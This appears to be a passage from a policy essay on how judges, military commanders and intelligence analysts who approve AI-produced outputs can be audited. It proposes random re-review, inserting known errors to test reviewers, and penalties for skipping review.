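Appeal courts can overturn a bad ruling without proving how it came about. But if a judge signs a correct AI draft without reading it, there is nothing to overturn, even though the same habit may later produce a wrong ruling. The confidentiality that protects judges' independence also prevents outsiders from seeing their drafts. Urgent orders are a particular problem because they can take effect before anyone has time to appeal.

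A low number of appeals doesn't show that reviews were real either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know how to object, or may fear the consequences. Disciplinary bodies could in principle punish a judge for not reading a draft, but they are usually reluctant to second-guess rulings. In the US federal courts, for example, a chief judge can dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a decision.

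Military commanders have the best access to targeting records and can punish careless staff. However, a commander who has demanded a thousand targets in a day has little reason to find out whether analysts approved them too quickly. Weapons reviewers can refuse to approve a system, but they examine it before it enters service and don't see the individual approvals that follow. Legislatures can hold hearings and cut funding, but, like suppliers, they depend on the military for information. The Senate committee's proposed repository of near misses would give Congress more information.

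Urgent decisions can still be audited later. An air-defence crew with one minute to act can't wait for a second opinion, but auditors could afterwards give a random sample of its decisions to another crew, with the same data and time limit, without revealing what happened. If the second crew also approved a mistaken shot, the fault probably lies in the system or the training.

In cyber attribution, intelligence overseers can examine intercepted messages and informants' reports, but often only after officials have acted on the conclusion. Outside analysts can work faster with published malware, as Kaspersky's researchers did when they exposed the false flag in Olympic Destroyer, though they can't check intercepts they haven't seen. The accused government can deny the charge, but other countries may dismiss the denial even if it is true. A mistaken public accusation may therefore bring the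 accuser no penalty beyond embarrassment.

Penalties for skipping a review would help in all three domains, but punishing reviewers for every missed error would encourage them to reject almost everything. Retraining, as at European airports, seems a better response to one person's low score. If a whole team scores badly, the institution should lose permission to use the tool until it gives reviewers more time or better evidence. This could work even for secret reviews, because an auditor with security clearance could report that a team caught 30 of 50 inserted errors without naming a target or a source.
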